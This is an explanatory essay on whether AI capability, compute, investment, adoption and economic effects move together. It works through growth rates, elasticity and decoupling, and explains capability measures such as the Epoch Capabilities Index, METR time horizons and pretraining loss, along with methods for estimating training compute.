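# Do AI capability, compute, investment, adoption and social effects move together? How to tell

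## The trends and what it means for them to move together

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters try to estimate how quickly AI systems will improve and what effects that will have. They work from several measured series: the money companies invest in chips and data centres, the computing power used to train models, the models' test scores, the number of people and firms using them, and changes in output, jobs and daily life. These series can move separately, so forecasters need to test each pair separately. Many forecasts instead treat them as one rising trend and take news about any of them as evidence about the rest.

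Two findings from November 2026 fit poorly with the single-trend view. On 5 November METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's central estimate, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is that Anthropic was improving its Claude models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times. Four days later the economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that the data-centre buildout had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, and described the signs of higher productivity from AI as "debatable and not large". US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also judge the effects on aggregate productivity growth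 small so far.

Both findings can be true. METR's finding is about the pace of improvement at one company, mostly on tasks with clear answers. Furman's is about the level of output in a whole country, and the 0.3 percent comes from demand for buildings and equipment, not from people working better with AI. But forecasters who expect faster capability gains to speed up the economy have to say which economic series they expect to change, by how much and after how long.

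### From investment to social effects

The series are usually thought to form a causal chain. Capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets, buys chips and the data centres that house them. Carollo and colleagues divide data-centre work into research, which often consists of many small experimental training runs; training, which fits a new model; and inference, which runs a finished model for users. Research and training produce capability. Capable models attract users if the price is acceptable, and their use changes what firms and workers produce, with further effects on employment, prices and daily life.

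The chain is also a loop, because revenue from users helps to pay for the next round of chips. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. But Carollo and colleagues attribute the surge in data-centre investment to expected future demand as well as current demand. So the chain has no natural starting point. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note on which indicators to watch, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) start from capability improvements and falling costs. They expect these to come before broad investment and adoption by firms, and effects on aggregate productivity and employment to come last.

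Some of these links are true almost by definition. The computing power a company buys, for example, equals the dollars it spends multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. According to *Trends in AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and training compute, the arithmetic operations that go into training one model, by a factor of 5. Together these imply that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.43 a year (5 divided by 3.5), close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 1.49 for chips. The periods differ (since 2020 for training compute, since 2023 for chips), but the figures should nearly agree if all of them are roughly right. Their agreement is therefore a check on the data and is little evidence about AI itself.

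Effective compute is also defined as a product. It is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields. Researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency from how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result. Effective compute therefore rises with capability partly because of how it is measured, so a close fit between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

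Investment also counts directly towards GDP, whatever happens to AI capability. In Furman's simulation, data-centre spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that, and imports do not add to GDP. The rest would have raised GDP slightly even if nobody had found a use for the models. A rise in GDP during a building boom is therefore poor evidence that AI is making the economy more productive.

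The other links are behavioural, meaning they depend on choices that can change, such as how a company divides its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose slowing AI development by moving compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers. They give a made-up disclosure form in which a lab devotes 64 percent of its compute to capabilities research and 19 percent to serving customers. In their example, reallocation changes these shares to 19 percent for research and 51 percent for customers. With the same stock of chips, capability would grow more slowly and the capacity for use would more than double.

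Firms also choose whether to use AI. Soto and colleagues point out that measures of the tasks a model can complete show technical feasibility, while adoption depends on whether using the model is worth the cost. That includes the fixed cost of fitting AI into a firm's own systems and the running cost of inference. Gains on individual tasks can also lead to smaller gains for the whole firm. If programmers write code 10 percent faster but testing or approval causes the delays, the firm's output may hardly increase.

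Forecasters came to treat the whole chain as one trend largely because its early links were so regular. The idea that computing power determines what machines can do goes back at least to the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1976, and data from 2010 onward seemed to support it. Epoch AI finds that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, mostly because spending increased. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took about 4.7 × 10^17 operations to train, while GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took 3.1 × 10^23, about 660,000 times as many. Also in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws showing that a language model's pretraining loss (how badly it predicts text it has not seen) falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. That same year, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, then projected when companies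 could afford it.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends that reasoning to the whole economy with a simulation model in which investment builds up effective compute, effective compute automates a growing share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Capital adjustment costs and production bottlenecks add friction to this loop. The paper acknowledges that the model leaves out data availability and treats the set of tasks as fixed. The original regularity also now covers less of the training process. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, where models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

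### Growth rates, stocks and flows

Most charts of these series use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, and a quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year appears as a straight line. One can state the slope of that line in three ways. If the series grows by a factor g each year, then:

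- its growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year is log₁₀ g;
- its doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ g.

For training compute, g is 5. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and doubles every 5.2 months (12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699). At that pace it grows 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude, in a little under six years, which matches the growth Epoch AI reports since 2020. The table below applies the same conversions to other Epoch AI series and to US labour productivity. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that this productivity grew roughly 2.5 percent over the year to early 2026.

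| Series | Growth factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5 | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| Training cost | 3.5 | 0.54 | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 0.40 | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 0.17 | 1.7 years |
| US labour productivity | 1.025 | 0.01 | 28 years |

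A logarithmic chart can make slowdowns look minor. If annual growth in training compute fell from 5x to 3x, the slope on a base-10 chart would drop only from 0.70 to 0.48, but after four years compute would be about an eighth of what it would have been at the old rate.

Growth factors also require a scale with a true zero, which many measures of capability lack. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI fits from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That rise can't be converted into a percentage. As Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability*, Epoch AI once put the model GPT-5 at 2.7 and, after changing the scale, now puts it at 150, so 14 points could be a large or a small proportion depending on the convention. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model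 completes with a given probability, does have a zero and rises exponentially. Lewis argues that the ECI's straight line and the time horizon's steep curve show essentially the same trend on different axes. Whether capability appears to grow exponentially therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

Confusing stocks with flows causes a different kind of error. A flow is an amount per period, such as capex per year or chips sold per quarter. A stock is the total accumulated by a given date, such as all the chips in working order. Suppose companies add 100 units of computing power in the first year, 250 in the second and 625 in the third. The flow grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, while the stock goes from 100 to 350 to 975, growing by a factor of 3.5 and then 2.8. If purchases stay at 625 in the fourth year, the flow stops growing, but the stock still rises by 64 percent, to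 1,600 (ignoring chips that wear out). The computing power available to AI companies can therefore grow rapidly even when capex is flat.

GDP, by contrast, is itself a flow, so data-centre spending adds to its growth only while that spending is rising as a share of GDP. Furman estimates that if above-trend spending levelled off at 1.6 percent of GDP, the boost to output would reach about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028 and then stop growing.

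### Four meanings of moving together

In its weakest sense, "moving together" means that two series go in the same direction. This is almost useless as evidence when both have a strong trend. World population and training compute have both risen every year since 2010, so their correlation would be high but meaningless. It is more useful to check whether both series grow unusually fast in the same years.

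A stricter reading of "move together" requires two series to grow at the same rate, so that the ratio between them stays constant. Few AI series meet this standard. Training compute for a frontier model has grown by a factor of 5 a year and the computing power of newly sold chips by a factor of 2.5, so the ratio between them doubles every year. This cannot continue indefinitely. If a frontier training run used 1 percent of what a year's new chips could deliver, then at those rates a frontier run would need all of it in under seven years. Unequal growth may therefore point to a coming limit, but it does not show that the two series are no longer linked.

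Stable elasticity is the more useful standard for most purposes. Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 percent change in another, and for large changes it can be calculated as the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates. Suppose that in a hypothetical industry compute grows fivefold in a year and revenue grows threefold. The elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is log 3 ÷ log 5, or 0.68. If compute growth then slows to threefold a year and the elasticity stays the same, revenue will grow about 2.1-fold. Compute and revenue grew at different rates in both years, and both slowed, but because the elasticity held, a forecaster could have used it to predict revenue growth from compute growth.

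None of this shows that one series causes the other. US productivity growth has risen in recent years alongside AI investment, yet Carollo and colleagues find that the pickup mostly predates the current AI innovations. Causation can also run in both directions, as when better models bring in revenue that buys the compute for further improvements. A stable elasticity may be good enough for forecasting while nothing disrupts this loop. It is a much poorer guide to what would happen if a regulator capped compute or investors withdrew, because that depends on how compute affects revenue, separate from how revenue affects compute.

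### What counts as decoupling

"Decoupling" has an established meaning in environmental policy. *Indicators to Measure Decoupling of Environmental Pressure from Economic Growth*, an OECD report, uses it for cases where an environmental pressure, such as sulphur emissions, grows more slowly than the economic activity driving it. The decoupling is relative if the pressure is still growing and absolute if it is stable or falling. That definition suits pollution, where one-for-one growth is a sensible starting assumption. For AI, it would give the same answer in every case. Labour productivity growing at 2.5 percent a year would count as decoupled from training compute growing fivefold a year, and would have done so in every year since 2010.

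To tell cases apart, a definition of decoupling has to concern the relation between two series, not their growth rates. In this stricter sense, decoupling is a lasting change in that relation that neither delay nor measurement error explains. In the hypothetical industry above, compute and revenue would decouple if compute kept growing fivefold a year while revenue growth dropped to 1.5-fold and stayed there, lowering the elasticity from 0.68 to 0.25. Two series that were always weakly linked have not decoupled, because their relation has not changed. A trend break, a date after which one series grows at a lastingly different rate, is also not decoupling if the other series adjusts in proportion.

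A delay is easy to mistake for decoupling, particularly after an acceleration. Suppose productivity responds to capability three years late. While capability grows steadily, the lag doesn't show in their growth rates, because both are constant. If capability growth then doubles, productivity keeps growing at its old rate for three years, so the measured elasticity falls by half and recovers only when the response arrives. This is one reason the contrast between METR's finding and Furman's cannot by itself settle whether capability and productivity move together.

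Measurement can produce a false break in either direction. The ECI rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training, so capability appears to have pulled away from training compute. Lewis suspects part of the acceleration comes from the tests, because many new reasoning benchmarks appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models.

The choice of dates also matters, as the OECD warns about its own indicators. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An analyst whose data ended in mid-2024 could have wrongly concluded that spending no longer bought better hardware, because the next generation of chips had not yet reached most buyers.

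## Measuring capability over time

To track AI capability over time, researchers usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They can chart progress simply by plotting the best score at each date. Few such charts stay useful for long, so researchers have also built measures that combine many tests or don't use tests at all.

### Why single benchmarks make poor time series

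According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models come close to the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that at release the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench. A chart of these scores will now go flat even if later models improve quickly.

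A benchmark becomes less precise well before scores reach its ceiling. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the loss with a deliberately simple model. A score of 50 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 places an AI system on the ECI scale to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95 percent only to within about 4.

Contamination and faulty scoring are harder to see on a chart. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to write a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. For more than a year the benchmark was a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had lost its value, as Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified*. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct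 solutions.

These two faults distort a time series in opposite directions. Suppose the tests reject correct solutions to 10 percent of the problems. A model that solves every problem without remembering the original fixes will score 90 percent, and progress will appear to stop there. A model that remembers those fixes from its training data may score higher, because they pass the tests, so gains above 90 percent would mostly reflect memorization.

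Scores on the same benchmark can also change because maintainers remove bad questions and add harder ones, or because developers give the same model more or less time to reason. Epoch AI therefore records the date of the FrontierMath version and the model's reasoning setting, such as "medium" or "high". Press releases often omit these details, so a series built from them may show changes in the test rather than in capability.

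### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built the ECI to outlast individual benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Marks from an easy exam and a hard one aren't directly comparable, but if enough students sat both, their results show how much harder the second exam was. Similarly, results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one make scores on the two comparable.

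Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, also called its discrimination. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

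ARC-AGI, for example, is a set of visual puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.97, and the formula gives an expected score of 72 percent. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model should score 59 percent. ARC-AGI is better at separating models of similar strength, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, compared with 13 on ARC-AGI.

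Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only the benchmark scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the ECI can serve as an independent check on the link between compute and capability.

However, the scores don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between these two models.

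According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the index's formula, both rises multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor (about 8 for a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope). This comparison assumes that equal changes in odds are equal improvements in ability, and Lewis argues that no existing measure has a unit that always stands for the same amount of "better".

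In 2026 Epoch AI began fitting the index with a Bayesian model. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives two benefits of the change, better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian fit starts with a wide range of possible values for each quantity and works out which combinations are plausible given the scores. The published ECI is the average of a model's plausible values, and its 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 162.48 with an interval from 159.33 to 165.76, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.71 with an interval from 158.95 to 164.88. The intervals overlap almost entirely, but an analyst can still compare the models by the share of plausible combinations in which Claude Fable 5 scores higher. The two anchor models have no interval, because Epoch AI sets their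 scores by definition.

The index has its own weaknesses. Developers can tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is excellent in its field. Combining benchmarks also does not remove their ceilings. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

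#### Working out a slope

The quickest way to get a growth rate from the ECI is to take two models and divide the difference in score by the time between them. In Epoch AI's table, built on data from 1 September 2026, o1-mini (12 September 2024) scores 136.64 and Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026) scores 162.48. The difference is 25.84 points over 635 days (1.74 years), or 14.9 points a year.

Epoch AI's own figure is 14 points a year, the slope of a straight line fitted to all 13 reasoning models that set a record on release. The line passes slightly above o1-mini (137.30) and slightly below Claude Fable 5 (161.95), so a calculation from those two scores alone gives a higher rate. Starting three months later, with o1 (142.67), gives only 13.4 points a year. A fitted line is less sensitive to the choice of first and last model, but it still depends on which models Epoch AI counts as reasoning models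 and where the line begins.

Measurement error matters more over short periods. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, equal to nearly half a year's progress at the fitted rate. Comparing two leading models released a few months apart can therefore show very fast growth or none, even if the underlying pace hasn't changed.

All the scores in such a calculation should come from the same fit. Epoch AI estimates everything again each time it adds models or benchmarks, so a model's score can change even if its own results haven't. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* but 153.06 in the September table. The September scores show a rise of 17 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5. Combining the old score for Gemini 3 Pro with the new one for Claude Fable 5 gives only 15.3 points a year, an apparent slowdown that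 comes entirely from the refit.

The same caution applies to published slopes. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, late November 2026) cites 16.6 points a year as Epoch AI's frontier trend, compared with 14 in the September analysis. A forecaster would have to apply both fits to the same list of models before interpreting the difference as an acceleration.

### Time horizon

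To estimate a model's time horizon at 50 percent success, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first have people with relevant skills do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then give the model the same tasks and record which attempts succeed. Finally they fit a logistic curve relating success to human time. One way to write it is

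P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is 50 percent. Mathematically this is the ECI formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The ECI infers difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR gets it by timing people.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours and β is 1. It will complete 80 percent of tasks that take people one hour and 20 percent of tasks that take them 16 hours. If β is 0.5, the time horizon is still four hours, but the model reaches 80 percent only on 15-minute tasks. Models with the same time horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability. A company that needs a model to succeed four times out of five should look at the 80 percent horizon.

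AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with a METR researcher, uses Claude Opus 4.5 as an example, with a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long people needed for tasks the model has a 50 percent chance of completing, and the model itself may have needed far less. The result also depends on who is timed, since a newcomer to a program takes longer to repair it than its author does. Doubling every human time in the test would double every time horizon but leave the growth rate unchanged. Growth rates are therefore more trustworthy than levels, provided the timing errors are similar for short and long tasks.

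The main difficulty now is a shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Estimates above about 16 hours are unreliable because they depend on extending the curve past nearly all the data. For example, if a test's longest tasks are ten that take people eight hours each, and β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete between six and seven of them and a model with a 32-hour horizon should complete eight, so one or two lucky attempts could double the estimate.

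METR has responded with a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1, which adds longer tasks and drops flawed ones. But a skilled person has to work on every long task for a day or more, so lengthening the test is slow and expensive, while models are improving quickly. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Once a model's ability exceeds what the tasks can measure, it is more honest to report a lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours", than a point estimate. However, a series that ends in lower bounds can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed down.

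When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that ratio still held, 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase. The conversion is a useful rough check, but not a sound way to fill in time horizons that METR can't measure.

### Pretraining loss

Measuring pretraining loss requires no tasks, only text that the model has not seen, which it predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token after the first, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The table applies this calculation to two imaginary models.

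| Next token | Probability, model A | −ln | Probability, model B | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| Average (loss) | | 2.30 | | 1.61 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 10 for model A and 5 for model B. On average, model A's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and model B's are as uncertain as a choice among five.

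In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for using loss as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki holds that AI developers' many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a very large amount of data. On that view, the quality of prediction is the thing to track. Loss is also practical because developers can use the same test text for years, and no model is close to predicting it perfectly. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) observes that loss has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

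Pachocki published losses for OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that loss across the 13 models in the series has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

Changes in test conditions can distort such a series. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 1,000. If the passage has 1,000 tokens, the average loss is 1.00. A new tokenizer that splits the passage into 900 longer tokens raises the average to 1.11, even if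 the model predicts the text just as well. Dividing both totals by the number of characters in the passage fixes this, but requires access to the raw results.

The choice of test text matters as well. OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, so their losses could fall faster than their general ability to predict text improves. Ivanov tested this on open-weight models and found that code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection all led to much the same conclusions. Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki, points out that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. Kaplan also warns that developers could change the measured loss by altering how they train a model or format the test.

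A forecaster can't work out what a model can do from its loss alone, even if the loss is measured perfectly. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics. But as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a comment that thezvi quotes, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### When the measures disagree

Loss and benchmark indices can rank the same models in different orders. The table below uses Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The index scores in that comparison come from Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks and so isn't interchangeable with Epoch AI's. The last column adds Epoch AI's scores.

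| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. The 18-point gap equals about 16 months of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below o1 and o3 on both indices. Both indices put the models in the same order, so Anthropic's choice of benchmarks can't explain why that order differs from the order by loss.

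Reinforcement learning is most of the explanation. It comes after pretraining, so it doesn't affect the loss. The model attempts problems, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programs a computer can test, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. Models learn to work through a problem in many steps before answering, to notice mistakes and to use tools. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and the later stages as letting it use that knowledge. According to Pachocki, reasoning step by step doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

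GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, beat GPT-4o by about 9 points on Epoch AI's index, which shows that pretraining still improves capability. But capability can also rise with little change in loss. Kaplan reports nearly equal losses for three models from a single company, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but scores of 130, 133 and 140. thezvi finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on Epoch AI's index, so measuring only loss would have missed nearly all of that progress.

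Ivanov's study estimates how much of the rise in ECI scores is not captured by pretraining loss. It fits the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to two variables, the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. Together they account for 90 percent of the variation in scores. At a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, which rose by 13.3 points a year. So loss tracks capability but leaves out much of its improvement over time.

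Ivanov says the result may not carry over to closed models. Factors other than reinforcement learning could also have raised scores at a given loss. If makers of open-weight models tuned them more heavily to popular benchmarks over this period, some of the 6.9 points would reflect better test preparation.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on which relationship a forecaster wants to test. Loss is the natural choice for testing whether more pretraining compute still produces better pretrained models, provided the models come from one developer and are compared on the same text with the same tokenizer. The compute figure should then cover only pretraining. Reinforcement learning compute can't lower the loss, so including it would make pretraining look less productive than it was.

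The ECI is better for tracking progress across several years and developers, as long as all the scores come from the same fit. Its relation to compute should be expressed in points per tenfold increase in compute. The time horizon is better for estimating how long a software task a model can complete at the success rate the work requires, as long as the test contains enough tasks of that length.

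A hospital can't learn from any of the three whether a model can summarise its patient records. A narrow benchmark would be more informative if it resembled the work and the best models were still far from saturating it. A trial on the hospital's own records would be better still, because benchmark scores don't always carry over to real work.

Forecasters should also choose their measure before they see the results. Otherwise, they could cite loss to argue that progress stalled between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, or the ECI to argue that it was rapid. When two reasonable measures support different conclusions, forecasters should report both and state which stage of training each one covers.

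## Measuring compute and the spending behind it

"Compute" can mean the operations in one training run, the chips a laboratory uses, the chips sold in a quarter or all the AI chips in the world. Recent growth rates for these measures range from about 2.5 to 5 times a year. A forecaster who applies the rate for training runs to chip sales will overestimate sales by a factor of two after one year and four after two years.

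### Four quantities with one name

Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) in a training run. The other three quantities are capacities, the number of operations a set of chips can perform per second. Researchers usually state them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* weights each chip by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three.

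Peak speed is only a rough guide to how much useful work a chip can do. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counts in H100-equivalents can therefore understate how fast the supply of AI services is growing.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy the new H100, it grew by a factor of about 6. There are signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

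The installed stock is harder to estimate because chips are installed some time after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amount to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

The stock's growth depends on sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so buyers must have added about 13.3 million of the 20 million that year. If they add 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million. That is 2.7 times its 2025 level, close to Epoch AI's November figure of 2.6. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's annual growth will gradually approach 2.5 times as well.

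OpenAI's total compute is the best documented of any AI laboratory's. The company has published the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI uses the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had to convert these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which means compute grew roughly fourfold each year.

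Spending offers a check on that estimate. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud compute in 2025. If its capacity averaged 1.05 million H100-equivalents, the midpoint of the estimates for the start and end of the year, it paid about $1.74 per H100-equivalent per hour. That is a plausible rental price, so the power and spending figures support each other.

Estimates for other laboratories are less precise. Anthropic probably had a million or more H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is wide, from about 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that these figures count the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute behind ChatGPT and Claude, so counting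 only the chips they own would leave it out.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5 times | since 2020 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| OpenAI's total capacity | about 4 times | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| World's installed stock | about 3 times | 2025 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |

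### Estimating the compute of one run

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a laboratory runs 25,000 of them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, the run takes

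25,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4 = 7.8 × 10^25 operations.

The second method starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's list of models. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should include only the active ones.

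Both methods need facts that developers of closed models rarely publish. Epoch AI's list has estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.3 × 10^25) and GPT-4.5 (2.1 × 10^26), both released in February 2025, and for xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10^26), released that July. It has none for GPT-5 or any later Claude model. Reinforcement learning makes outside estimates even harder because the model produces much of its training material by attempting problems, and an outsider would have to know how many attempts it made and how long they were.

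The growth rate for training runs in 2026 is therefore partly an extrapolation. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier. This is growth of 4.2 times a year, within Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. But if no developer had trained a larger model since Grok 4, the average from GPT-3 to December 2026 would be only 3.1 times a year.

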